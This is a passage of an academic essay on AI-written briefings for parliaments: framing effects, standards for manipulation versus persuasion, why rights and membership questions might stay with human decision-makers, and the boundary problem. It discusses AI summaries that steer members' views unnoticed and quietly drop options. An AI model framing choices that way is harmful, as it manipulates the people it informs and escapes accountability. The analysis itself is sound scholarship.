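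"Costs of early naturalisation" and "Years without a vote" are emphasis frames too, and they have no neutral version. A briefing that uses both headings must put one of them first. Giving each the same number of pages presents the two considerations as equally important, but their relative importance is part of what the members are supposed to decide. Tversky and Kahneman compare changes of frame to seeing mountains from different places. A traveller who sees two peaks change places in apparent height knows that one impression must be wrong, because mountains have a true height, but there is no comparable standard for preferences.

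Druckman reviews experiments by Thomas Nelson, Zoe Oxley and colleagues suggesting that people consciously think about how important the considerations in a frame are, rather than simply absorbing whichever one they heard most recently. This is somewhat reassuring about emphasis framing in newspaper articles, but perhaps less so about AI writing assistants, because most people in the experiments with AI assistants didn't notice that their views had moved.

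### When frames compete

Most framing experiments show people one side of an issue or nothing at all. Dennis Chong and James Druckman argued in 2007 that these experiments exaggerate how much framing matters in real politics, according to adambrown.info's *Framing public opinion in competitive democracies*. In their experiments, on urban growth and on a rally by an extremist group, competition between frames changed their influence but didn't remove it. How convincing a frame was mattered more than how often people heard it.

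Discussion can also help. Druckman and Nelson, in *Framing and Deliberation*, found that it removed the effect of an earlier frame when people brought conflicting perspectives to it, but not when they shared the same perspective. A parliamentary debate is therefore a weaker check on a briefing if every member has read the same one.

Druckman also repeated the disease experiment with party labels on the programmes. The students in it chose the certain option as follows:

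| Label on the certain option | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 68% | 24% | 44 points |
| The student's own party | 74% | 59% | 15 points |
| The opposing party | 29% | 18% | 11 points |

The labels made the wording matter much less, but they also had a large effect themselves. With the "saved" wording, changing the label from the student's party to its opponent cut support for the certain option by 45 points. A party label is a better reason for a choice than a synonym, because it gives some information about who supports the programme. But Druckman concedes that people who rely on such labels may expose themselves to manipulation by party leaders.

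### Three standards

Druckman lists several of other scholars' definitions of manipulation. Influence might count as manipulation if it relies on incorrect or biased information, if it produces different preferences from those people would form with the best available information, or if it leads people to act against their interests. Applying any of these definitions requires answering a question that is usually in dispute. Every sentence of the citizenship briefing is true, but members disagree about what the best information is and what is in the country's interests.

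Three other standards avoid having to say what the right preference would have been:

- Robustness: the choice would survive a different, equally accurate briefing.
- Endorsement: people would stand by the choice after learning how the briefing was framed.
- Accountability: people can identify and remove whoever set the frame.

Robustness is the strictest test. Members fail it if their votes depended on whether the summary opened with employment or with ties to the country. But it also penalises people for finding a question difficult. Suppose a member supports the reform if her w, the weight she gives to voting relative to ties, is above 0.6, and the summary's opening can move w by 0.1 in either direction. A member who starts at 0.9 will vote the same way whichever version she reads, but one who starts at 0.65 may not, even if she has thought about the bill for longer.

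The number of votes that must change to reverse the result depends on the margin. If the reform passed by 310 votes to 290, eleven members changing sides would defeat it. Someone also has to decide which alternative briefings count. A twelve-page briefing about crimes committed by naturalised citizens could be accurate in every sentence, but few people would think a choice is members' own only if they would have made the same one after reading it. Excluding such a briefing requires a view about which considerations deserve space.

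Endorsement works better for the undecided member. After the vote, an official could show her the other openings and the missing seven-year option and ask whether she would still vote the same way. She might reply that the employment argument was good and that she had overlooked it.

Whether she can give a useful answer depends on the kind of choice. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people made two decisions about money side by side, and 73% picked a pair of options that together gave them a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the pair that offered the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750, which is better either way. When the researchers added up the amounts for a new group of 86 people, all of them chose the better pair. Adding up the amounts made the first group's mistake clear. In the disease problem, though, Tversky and Kahneman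 say it isn't obvious which preference a person should give up. The citizenship bill is more like the disease problem, so a member who learns how the summary influenced her may have no settled view to return to.

The framing may also have changed the values she uses to judge it. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, telling people about the bias didn't undo the change in their attitudes. And a member who has already defended her vote in public has an obvious reason to say she would cast it again.

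Accountability doesn't require anyone to know what a member was thinking. If a minister's office wrote the summary, members can question the minister and voters can remove the government. By this standard, a good deal of steering is acceptable as long as someone can be held responsible for it later. But somebody has to notice how the summary framed the choice, and removing the minister won't restore the old electorate if the five-year rule has already created new voters.

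The standards can disagree, as these three cases illustrate:

| Case | Robustness | Endorsement | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister's accurate speech changes a member's mind. She later studies the opposing case and keeps her new view. | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A language model's summary makes the same points with the same effect, and nobody can find out why it chose them. | Fails | Passes | Fails |
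| A member follows her party's note whatever the briefing contains. She later learns that the note left out a seven-year option she would have preferred. | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The member who listened to the minister surely made up her own mind, even though her choice failed the robustness test, so a choice doesn't have to be robust to be someone's own. The member who followed her party passed the test only because it changed the briefing and not the party's note, which was what influenced her.

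A combination of robustness and endorsement works better. Framing that changes someone's choice steers her if she would reject the change once she understood how it came about, and persuades her if she accepts the change after seeing the alternatives. By this standard, the language model persuaded the member who read its summary. But she was lucky, because nobody could have explained the choices made in the summary if they had misled her. Accountability matters for that reason, and because a parliament can't test every member after every vote, it needs someone who must answer for steering when it is discovered.

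### Options that drop out early

When members reconsider a choice, they can compare it only with alternatives they know about. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, since families, teachers and markets have always shaped what people want. Ji worries that an AI system may close off alternatives before people can understand them, yet leave people believing they chose freely.

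Ji builds on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, converting and drifting. A person who opts makes a major, often irreversible decision herself, knowing what she is giving up. Converting, as Ji uses the term, means being coerced into a new outlook. Drifting means being carried along by inertia or procedure. The distinction concerns how someone arrives at a future, not whether she likes it. Ji calls it an "illusion of opting" when conversion or drift looks like a real choice.

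Most of Ji's examples concern careers and other life choices. A parliament is usefully different because it has an opposition with a motive to find missing options, and it can amend a law later. But it can still drift. The research officer copies the bill's wording, the model lists the two periods that the wording suggests, the committee prints them, and the parties tell their members how to vote, all without anyone deciding against a period of seven years.

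Ji also points out that the illusion can arise when people have plenty of options. A briefing that compared every residence period from one year to fifteen would still leave out the question of whether citizenship should depend on years at all. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens or say how much opportunity to question the options would be enough. But it does identify a weakness in endorsement, because a member can approve of every option she was shown without ever seeing the one she would have wanted.

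### Is there an untouched will to protect?

In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, the political theorist Lisa Disch cites evidence that groups take shape and define their interests in response to what representatives propose "from the top down". She doesn't regard this as a defect. According to Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022), she argues that leaders help citizens take part in politics by building constituencies. She rejects an assumption behind many worries about framing, that citizens should form preferences first and representatives should respond to them. Researchers often expect this, and when they find that preferences depend on context, they conclude that democracy has a problem with its citizens. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) attributes the problem to the researchers' expectations.

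A foreign nurse, a doctoral student and a farm worker may not think of themselves as a group until a party starts campaigning for "residents without a vote". In that case, they had no shared opinion on the five-year rule before the campaign, so it could not have distorted one. If all political preferences form this way, there is no popular will free of influence that a reservation could protect from AI.

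Even fixed preferences wouldn't necessarily add up to a single will. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, illustrate this with seven voters and three candidates. With residence periods in place of the candidates, the rankings are:

| Members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Five years | Seven years | Ten years |
| 2 | Seven years | Ten years | Five years |
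| 1 | Ten years | Seven years | Five years |

If each member votes for one option, five years wins with four votes. If each member gives two points to her first choice and one to her second, seven years wins by 9 points to 8. Both methods are defensible, and the members' preferences are the same in both cases.

Disch is right that no one can find out what people would want if nothing influenced them. That doesn't make all influence equally good, and she doesn't claim it does. She judges the legitimacy of representation by its reflexivity, roughly how far the political system lets people examine and challenge the ways it represents them. Revel and Pénigaud reach a similar position on AI summaries of public opinion. They would use such a summary as a compass to help people see where they stand, but would not make it binding, because there is always more than one reasonable account of what a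 people wants.

A majority might come to support five years through a campaign in which a party argues for it, opponents attack the slogan, and newspapers ask why nobody has mentioned seven years. Or a majority might form after every member reads the same summary and no other version circulates. The campaign gives people a far better chance to discover what someone left out, although neither process reveals a will that was there all along.

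Disch's objection therefore applies most strongly to robustness, if robustness means looking for a preference that doesn't depend on any briefing. Endorsement requires only that people can reconsider, and accountability requires only that they can find and remove someone. But someone still has to choose the material people use to reconsider. These standards can show that one procedure is better than another, but not that a choice is wholly a person's own.

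### Civil servants, lobbyists and language models

The human advice that an AI briefing replaces isn't neutral either. A civil servant might also have left out the seven-year option, perhaps because her minister disliked it, and a lobbyist would have left out whatever hurt his client. A model has some advantages over both. It will generate the opposing case on request, and researchers can measure its leanings by asking it the same question many times, which is harder to do with a civil servant because she would remember being asked.

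A member knows which private interest pays a lobbyist and can discount what he says. Druckman lists the source's credibility among the things that affect whether emphasis framing works. Private companies design most of the leading models, but a model's summary reaches members under the research service's name, so they may extend their trust in the service to a company's design choices. Any slant may also be unintended, in which case members can't guess its direction from the company's interests.

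The people responsible are also harder to remove. A parliament can cancel a contract, but it can't dismiss the employees who trained the model, and they may work in a country where the parliament's voters have no say.

A model's framing is also hard to trace. Revel and Pénigaud argue that accountability requires someone with a reasonably coherent position, so that others know what to expect. Current models can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, and they are not liable for what they write. Revel and Pénigaud acknowledge that people invent reasons too, but an official can be morally responsible for misapplying a principle she claims to uphold. They are writing about summaries of citizens' opinions, where the model would speak for the public. In a research service, the director can take responsibility for every document, whether a person or a model drafted it. She could answer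 for her decision to use the model, though she might not be able to explain why it omitted seven years.

### When many offices use one model

A single slanted adviser matters less if other offices have advisers who slant in other directions. A simple model gives an idea of how much less. Suppose there are n offices, and that each briefing pushes its readers' w up or down by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Let ρ be the correlation between the pushes in any two offices. The standard deviation of the average push across the parliament is then:

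σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 100 offices and independent advisers, ρ is 0 and the average push is 0.1σ, because most of the pushes cancel. If every office reads the same text, ρ is 1 and nothing cancels. Even if ρ is only 0.25, the average push is about 0.5σ, five times as large as with independent advisers.

Human advisers were never fully independent. They went to the same universities, use the same official statistics and often serve the same minister. If their ρ is already 0.25, a single shared model would do no more harm by this measure if its pushes were about half the size of theirs. Offices that use the same model also write different prompts. Sensitivity to paraphrasing makes a model unreliable for one research officer, but it would also make the briefings in 100 offices less alike.

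Different prompts are less likely to help if all the model's answers share a tendency, such as measuring integration by employment or treating neighbouring countries' rules as the normal range. The government's office might ask for the case for five years, and the opposition's office might ask for the case for ten. They would get opposing arguments and the debate would look healthy, but if both briefings had left out seven years, comparing them wouldn't reveal the omission.

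## Why should people decide rights questions if an AI might judge better?

Developers may learn to fix slanted summaries and missing options. Suppose they do, and a future AI system also judges moral questions better than almost anyone. A parliament is debating whether police may search, without a warrant, the phone of anyone they arrest. The system has considered every argument the members will make and several they will miss, and its answer is more likely to be right than theirs. Palfrey's reason for keeping such choices with people is that AI can't tell which outcomes are worth pursuing, and that reason would no longer apply.

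The example assumes that rights questions have right answers and that someone could tell who finds them more often. Hutchinson (2009) doubts that anyone has reliable grounds for identifying correct decisions about rights. If that doubt is justified, nobody could show that the AI judges better, and the case for letting it decide would fail. But the argument for reserving these decisions to people is stronger if it holds even when the AI does judge better.

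### "Why them? Why not me?"

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that courts should not have the final say on whether a law violates rights. He imagines a country with a working parliament, decent courts and a population that mostly takes rights seriously. Its people still disagree about abortion, hate speech and the treatment of criminal suspects, and a bill of rights doesn't settle these disputes because each side can read its own position into it. They still need a common rule, so they need a procedure for choosing one that both sides can accept. Neither side can reasonably expect the other to accept a procedure chosen because it produces a particular answer.

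Waldron distinguishes two kinds of reason for choosing a decision procedure. Outcome-related reasons concern how likely the procedure is to reach the right answer, while process-related reasons concern who is entitled to take part, whatever the answer. For example, a parent on a bus has the right to decide whether to discipline her child, even if another passenger would decide better.

A citizen who disagrees with Parliament's vote on phone searches can ask why a few hundred members decided the matter and she didn't, and why the members who agreed with her didn't count for more. Parliament can answer that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the members, and that majority voting gives each opinion as much weight as possible while counting them all equally. A supreme court has a weaker answer, since nobody elected the judges and they too settle disagreements by counting votes.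 An AI system would have no answer based on how the decision was made, only the claim that it judges better.

That reply is a stronger objection to Waldron than his conclusion suggests. He says that if one institution were clearly superior at determining what rights people have, this would "weigh very heavily indeed" in its favour. He could dismiss the point for courts because he found no good evidence that they are superior, but the imaginary AI would come with that evidence. His argument would still give people a claim to take part, but it would no longer guarantee that this claim outweighs the AI's better judgment.

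Waldron ties participation more closely to rights in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, where he calls taking part in lawmaking "the right of rights". Waldron (1998), in *Participation*, denies that this means voting outranks free speech. His point is that recognising someone as having rights is partly trusting her to think responsibly about how her interests relate to other people's, so it would be odd to trust her with free speech but not with a vote on its limits. Maurino (2015) argues that the theory is consistent only if it assumes that rights-holders are equally capable of judging. That assumption would hold even if an AI judged better, because people would still be each other's equals. People might also need only enough capacity to judge, not the most. A competent patient, for example, may refuse an operation even though the surgeon understands it better. But her refusal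 mostly risks her own health, while a member who votes on phone searches puts other people's privacy at risk.

### Equality without a say

Thomas Christiano would have citizens choose society's aims and experts find the means. He also argues, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and they tend to favour their own interests and experience when they judge it. If one group imposed its view, everyone else would have reason to suspect that their interests counted for less. An equal say is a form of equal treatment that people can recognise even when a decision goes against them.

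An unbiased AI would remove the suspicion of self-interest, but it would also complicate the rest of the argument. John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes ranked some citizens above others, which rule by an AI need not do. In practice the company that trained the model might have great power, but in the ideal case everybody would be equally subject to the AI, just as a lottery would treat everybody equally.

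If nobody has a say, everyone's say is equal, so equality alone can't explain why people should decide. Waldron's version of the equality argument does better because he wants each person to have the greatest say compatible with an equal say for everyone else. That rules out giving nobody a say, since everyone's share could be larger. Christiano can add that people have an interest in living under arrangements that make sense to them, and in having others recognise them as capable of judging. These are reasons to value having a say even if the AI makes no mistakes.

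### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund argues against epistocracy, or rule by people who know more. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), he grants for the sake of argument that moral experts exist and would act in good faith. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he says that authority still doesn't follow from expertise, and he calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

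Estlund holds that an answer has to be acceptable to everyone whose objections are reasonable. Someone who objects that she isn't queen can be ignored, but an objection can be reasonable and still mistaken. People can reasonably deny that the pope is a moral expert, so his wisdom could not justify his ruling them even if it were real. Estlund applies this to Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He accepts that education helps a population govern itself, but a critic can reasonably suspect that the educated group also has some feature that makes its judgment worse, such as class prejudice. In an exchange on Cato Unbound (2006), he adds that such doubts count if reasonable citizens could have them, even if he doesn't share them.

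A citizen might accept that an AI has an excellent record and reasons very well about most cases, yet still suspect that its training left it with a blind spot about people like her. Her suspicion could be reasonable even if it is false.

Estlund's argument is also stronger than an older one from Aristotle, who thought that many people deliberating together would usually do better than the wisest few. Aristotle made an exception for someone so much wiser that consulting others would gain nothing, and thought such a person ought to rule. A sufficiently good AI would fit this exception, so democrats who rely only on the wisdom of groups would have to let it rule.

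Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's test rules out too much, because reasonable people can object to democracy and every other plausible form of government. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities also boss people around, often without knowing better. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund accepts that majorities are bosses but says his question isn't rhetorical, since some bosses may have a satisfactory answer.

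He thinks majority rule has one because, unlike epistocracy, it doesn't formally and permanently place some people under the rule of certain others. Landa and Pevnick (2019) doubt that this argument supports representative democracy, where elected members rule over those who elected them. The contrast with an AI is sharper, though, because a voter can remove a member or stand for election herself, but she can't become the AI.

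Mulligan is right that a test every government fails can't favour democracy, but the test can still compare governments. An AI would have trouble with it as long as reasonable people disagreed about how good the AI was. *Authority and Expertise* gives a reason to expect such disagreement. Citizens in a divided society may find it as hard to identify a reliable expert as to solve the original problem, or may have reason to trust different experts. A member who believes that suspects deserve strong protection will regard a model that agrees with her as the better judge. If everyone agreed that one system judged better, on grounds no one could reasonably dispute, Estlund's objection would lose most of its force.

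### Announcing the winner without an election

Some people who want to reserve these decisions for humans think that parts of democratic procedure are valuable whatever they produce. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, by the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024), examines projects that use language models to summarise public comments, draft compromises, run discussions and predict how individuals would vote. It compares these projects with six things that democracy is supposed to provide. Three of them matter apart from results. Democracy affirms people's equal standing, lets them authorise and control those who govern, and gives them a chance to take part in public life. It also gives losers a reason to accept defeat, lets opponents change each other's minds, and draws on knowledge scattered among many people.

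Even if an AI could perfectly predict each citizen's vote, using its predictions in place of votes would deny citizens the experience of taking part. It would also fix their preferences at the time the system learned them. A member who opposes phone searches on Monday might change her mind on Wednesday, after a colleague describes finding a kidnapped child through a suspect's messages. Lazar and Manuali conclude that people shouldn't automate the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves.

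Better technology would resolve some of their other objections. They say that models are opaque, that slight changes can alter the output, and that attackers could manipulate them. A majority vote is easy to check, so losers can see that they lost. An AI with a verifiable procedure might one day offer something similar.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, make a related argument about who should choose research questions. They assume that AI outperforms human scientists, then consider one that also understands human values perfectly. They still would not let it choose, because a community works out what it cares about partly by deliberating, and even a correct choice by the AI would bypass that process. They say that announcing the winner of an election would not replace holding it, even if a machine could predict the result with certainty.

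The analogy is convincing for research priorities, where a community's considered preference plausibly helps determine the right answer. It is harder to apply to rights, because the main purpose of a right is to protect a person from what others want. If searching a suspect's phone without a warrant wrongs her, a vote in favour doesn't make it acceptable. But a general right to privacy doesn't settle how long police may keep the phone, whether they may read old messages, or what counts as an emergency. Several answers may respect privacy, and a community can reasonably settle on one by arguing about it. Heidari and Mohseni's argument is therefore stronger for working out the details of a right than for deciding whether a person has it.

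### Taking a machine's word for it

An AI might influence rights decisions without any authority if people simply adopted its judgments. Moral deference means adopting a moral judgment because someone else holds it, without understanding the reasons for it. People defer to weather forecasters without embarrassment, but something seems wrong when a woman's only reason for believing that eating meat is immoral is that a friend told her so.

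The example comes from the philosopher Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Hills allows that the woman may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she lacks moral understanding and can't explain the judgment or work out what it implies for eggs or leather. If she gives up meat, she does the right thing without responding to the reasons that make it right. Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), also links the oddness of moral deference to the ideal of acting for the right reasons. In later work, McGrath argues that moral experts are hard to check. Anyone can compare a forecaster's record with the weather, but people have to use their own moral judgment to assess a moral expert's record.

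David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that such concerns can be self-indulgent. He considers someone who tends to support wars and later conclude that they were unjust, while her friend has judged them correctly from the start. If another war is under discussion, she lowers the risk of supporting something terrible by deferring to her friend. If she refuses because she wants to understand the matter herself, she puts other people at risk for the sake of her own moral achievement.

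Enoch has the stronger argument when the adviser's record is good and the decision can't wait. Hills identifies a real loss, but the suspect whose phone the police search has little reason to care how well a member understands her own vote. The friend in Enoch's example has also earned trust by the later standards of the person being advised, which partly answers McGrath. An AI could earn trust in the same way if people repeatedly came to regret rejecting its advice.

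The argument changes when a public rather than a person defers, because understanding can be spread among many people. Most members of parliament already follow a colleague who knows criminal procedure, and anyone who doubts her can question her. Heidari and Mohseni defend ordinary reliance on experts in science on the same grounds. A community still understands a result if some of its members do, but not if only the AI does. So Hills's worry is less serious for a parliament than for a person, as long as some members understand the reasons.

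Deference also has a cost for groups that it doesn't have for individuals. Waldron mentions a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they err independently, a majority is right more often than its average member, and larger groups do better. These are the chances that a majority is right for three levels of individual accuracy:

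| Chance that each voter is right | 9 judges | 601 members |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 38% | under 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 62% | 99% |

If every member has access to an AI that is right 95% of the time, a member who is right only 55% of the time would improve her own accuracy by following Enoch's advice and deferring to it. But if all the members defer, the parliament is right 95% of the time instead of 99%.

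Real members share parties, newspapers and prejudices, so their errors are far from independent and the 99% is much too high. The example still shows that advice good for one person may not be good for everyone to follow at once. And when a majority defers, the minority must live under a judgment it may have had good reason not to trust.

### Mistakes, checks and someone to blame

Other common arguments for reserving these decisions for people depend on AI being fallible, or on people being unable to confirm that it isn't. One is that constitutional mistakes are hard to reverse. In the United States, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so people could be stuck with an AI's error for decades.

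They could be stuck with their own errors for just as long. Irreversibility matters to the choice between human and machine only if one makes more mistakes than the other or takes longer to correct them. The expected number of years spent under a wrong rule is roughly:

chance of a mistake × years until someone corrects it

An AI that makes fewer mistakes than people could still do worse if its mistakes last longer. In an invented example, people who choose wrongly 30% of the time and take ten years to notice average 3 years of error per decision. An AI that is wrong only 10% of the time averages 4 if its mistakes last forty years. Its mistakes might last longer if people stopped debating rights and lost the ability to recognise a bad decision. Waldron reports similar speculation that US legislatures take rights less seriously because courts will correct them, though he doesn't know how far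 it is true. But an excellent AI might also find its own mistakes within a week. Irreversibility is a reason to move slowly and keep the power to change course, but it isn't by itself a reason for people to decide.

A better argument for now is that people need an independent check on AI. Heidari and Mohseni point out that past accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy on new questions, and that people can't confirm a system's reliability by relying entirely on that system. They admit that this reason would carry less weight if researchers could align AI with human aims and verify that they had, but their arguments from self-determination and the value of understanding would remain.

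A check is useful even when the checker is the worse judge. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, defends courts against Waldron without claiming that judges understand rights better than legislators. He would give both a veto over laws that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights. If a parliament passes 20% of the proposed laws that violate rights, and a court independently misses 10% of those that pass, only 2% get past both. But more harmless laws also fail. If each body wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless laws it considers, 19% fail. Fallon accepts such a tradeoff because he thinks failing to protect a fundamental right is usually a worse error than blocking a harmless law.

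His reasoning could justify giving an AI a veto, which people who want to reserve rights questions for humans may not welcome. It would also be a reason not to use the same AI to brief the parliament. If members passed every bill that the AI cleared, the parliament would no longer be a separate check, and 10% of the harmful bills would get through instead of 2%.

The last of these arguments is that someone must answer for the decision, which an AI system can't yet do. Heidari and Mohseni treat this as a fact about current arrangements, which communities could change because they decide whom to hold responsible. A future system might take part in the practices through which officials answer for what they do. Until then, the argument favours a human decision-maker, though more because a person can be held responsible for a bad decision than because a person has better moral judgment.

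### Judging procedures by their results

Instrumentalists reject the idea that anyone is entitled to a share of power regardless of results. Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that democracy is a tool that people should keep only if it leads to more just outcomes than the alternatives. The strongest reason for letting a better judge decide is that a vote helps to control other people's lives. A patient may have a right to run her own life badly, but nobody, including a member of parliament, has a similar right to help run other people's lives badly.

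Jason Brennan applies the same idea to incompetent voters. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) compares an electorate with a jury. A defendant has a legitimate complaint if jurors convict him without listening to the evidence, and so do citizens if ignorant voters impose laws on them. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post about his work, Brennan replies to Estlund by arguing that incompetent people aren't entitled to rule, which doesn't require him to claim that experts are.

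The reply succeeds against Estlund's slogan, but it doesn't justify handing decisions to an AI just because the AI judges better, since competence is a threshold. A juror who follows the evidence carefully is competent even if a retired judge would do better, and a careful parliament doesn't become incompetent when someone builds a superior machine. Arneson's argument does apply to a better AI, because it is comparative.

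Instrumentalists can cite many historical cases of majorities getting rights questions wrong. In 1964, about 65% of California voters approved a measure that overturned the state's protections against racial discrimination in housing, and the US Supreme Court struck it down three years later. The Condorcet table also shows that when prejudice makes each voter slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a large majority is almost certain to be wrong.

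Waldron has a partial answer. He distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake. Losing a vote isn't oppression in itself, and on abortion or affirmative action, people whose rights are at stake are found on both sides. Tyranny of the majority is a danger when the people who lose are also the people whose rights are at stake, as when white legislators vote for white privilege and outvote Black ones. He concedes that his argument fails where a majority is hostile to an isolated minority. He also notes that courts have failed such minorities, as when the US Supreme Court allowed the wartime internment of Americans of Japanese descent. By contrast, Britain's Parliament legalised abortion and homosexual acts between consenting men in the 1960s without any court forcing it to.

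Majorities have denied rights, but this doesn't show that another decision-maker will protect those rights. Waldron says that depends entirely on whether the judges share the majority's prejudice, and one could ask the same about a model trained on what the majority wrote. But in this example, we assume the AI doesn't share that prejudice. Waldron's theory gives a minority facing a hostile parliament and hostile courts no reason to prefer the human decision.

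Constitutional courts pose a further problem for anyone who wants these choices to stay human, because they already take many rights questions away from voters. Waldron can object to judges and AI systems alike, but someone who supports judicial review can't exclude AI on the ground that citizens have a right to decide, and needs a reason to prefer human judges. *Democracy and Judicial Review* defends courts because they let individuals assert their rights against the government much as they would against each other, whether or not this leads to better decisions. Yet an AI tribunal could also hear a claim and order the government to stop. Human judges are easier to hold responsible, and they live under the law they interpret, but these are weaker grounds for excluding AI than a right to self-government.

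Waldron warns against comparing an idealised court with a real legislature. The same warning applies to comparing a careful parliament with a flawed chatbot, or a flawless AI with a parliament that read only a summary. Lazar and Manuali would hold AI to a higher standard than people, partly because one model's biases can affect so many cases. That is a reason to demand more evidence before relying on a model, but people still need to compare the likely results of human and AI decisions.

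Arneson's argument shows that participation can't justify an unlimited number of rights violations. If people could establish that an AI would prevent thousands of wrongful imprisonments that parliament would allow, reserving such decisions for people would be hard to defend. Waldron's own concession supports this. But instrumentalists lack an agreed way to establish that an AI would do better on disputed questions. People can check whether an AI predicts reoffending, but to check whether it is right about phone searches, they must already have a view about them. As long as that is so, each side will judge the AI's record differently, and the case for leaving the decision with people is strong.

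*Estlund on Epistocracy* suggests another reason that instrumentalists should accept. The options available may depend on who chooses. If people would obey a fairly good law they made themselves but resist a better one imposed by an AI, the fairly good law may protect more rights.

### Deciding and advising

Most of these arguments concern who has authority, so they count much more against letting an AI decide than against letting it advise. Estlund observes that a wise elite could benefit from public discussion and then retire to vote alone. Citizens could likewise listen to a wise AI's arguments and then vote without it. Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, also holds that algorithms should assist political decision-makers and not replace them. Waldron would even allow courts to issue a formal warning that a law may violate rights, as British courts can, as long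 as parliament has the last word. An AI could give such warnings.

Lazar and Manuali are stricter and would keep language models well away from formal decision-making. They would use them in the wider public debate, for instance to help citizens find and understand information. But they accept that summaries of public comments could help governments if they were accurate and free of political slant, so their objection to this kind of advice depends mostly on its quality.

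Authority arguments support a human choice only in the authority sense, because they protect a member's right to vote but don't cover how she uses it. She could ask the excellent AI for a verdict on every rights question and copy its answer each time. Neither Waldron's claim to participation nor Estlund's question about bosses would rule this out, because she could stop whenever she liked.

The case for letting people choose for their own reasons needs support from the arguments about understanding and deliberation. Those arguments count against verdicts given without reasons, and against everyone relying on the same verdict, but not against an AI that explains its reasons and answers objections. Heidari and Mohseni would let people adopt an AI's proposals if they set the standards for judging them, can state their own reasons for agreeing, and keep real power to refuse. A member who reads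 the AI's case for requiring a warrant, tests it against the kidnapping example and still finds it convincing has done more than defer to the AI. If her only reason is that the AI is usually right, she may well be voting for the better law, but parliament will need someone else to explain why it is better.

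## Why is membership the hardest case?

Waldron's defence of parliaments depends on being able to tell people who lose a vote that they had the same say as everyone else. Parliament can't say that to a nurse who has lived in the country for seven years as a foreigner. She would qualify for citizenship under a five-year rule but not under the present ten-year one, so the members are voting partly on whether she gets a vote. Christiano's argument for an equal say also doesn't by itself settle who should have one.

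### A vote needs voters

The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings noted in 1956 that the people can't decide anything until somebody decides who the people are. Political theorists call the group entitled to take part in a democratic decision the demos. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that almost all the great political philosophers had neglected the question of who belongs to it. In 1983, the American political scientist Frederick Whelan named the difficulty of defining the demos the boundary problem.

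Suppose the country has 900 citizens and 100 foreigners who have lived there for between five and ten years, and it holds a referendum on the citizenship bill. Of these people, 414 citizens (46%) and 95 foreigners support the five-year rule. The reform fails if only citizens vote, but passes by 509 to 491 if the foreigners vote too.

A preliminary vote on whether the foreigners may take part wouldn't settle the question, because that vote needs an electorate too. If people vote on it as they would on the bill, the citizens voting alone would keep the foreigners out, while the full thousand would let them in. The same would happen in a further vote on who may take part in the preliminary one, and in any vote added after that.

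In 1959, Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted by about two to one in favour. Both referendums followed the rules. If a proper vote by the existing electorate is enough to make a membership rule legitimate, then excluding women in 1959 was as legitimate as including them in 1971.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter accepted something like this and thought every people had to define itself. Dahl replied in *Democracy and Its Critics* that a small ruling party could then call itself the people and its dictatorship a democracy. If Dahl is right, the standard for a good membership rule has to come from outside the vote. The principle "let the people decide" excludes an AI system from deciding the citizenship bill, but it doesn't settle whether the nurse is one of the people.

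### Who should vote on the citizenship bill?

Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), argues that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. The nurse would vote on the bill, and so would relatives abroad who could join her once she became a citizen. But whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which he accepts could mean nearly everyone in the world.

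Nobody could run a parliament by giving everyone affected by a bill a vote on it, and doing so would give a person with a tiny interest in the bill the same vote as someone with a large one. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Somebody would then have to measure the stakes before the vote, so the analyst's estimates would determine how much say each person had.

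In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), Arash Abizadeh argues from force rather than interests. He holds that a state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through a process in which they can take part. Border guards and deportation officers use force against foreigners, so he concludes that citizens may not settle border policy alone. David Miller replied in 2010 that coercion forces a person into a particular course of action, whereas a guard who turns someone away usually only prevents her from doing one thing. Their dispute matters for the relatives abroad, but much less for the nurse, who pays the country's taxes, obeys its criminal law and could lose her permit.

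But a tourist must also obey the criminal law, and few people think she should vote. A principle based on coercion therefore has to specify how long, or how thoroughly, a person must live under a state's power before she has a claim to a say. Parliament faces almost the same question when it chooses between five years and ten.

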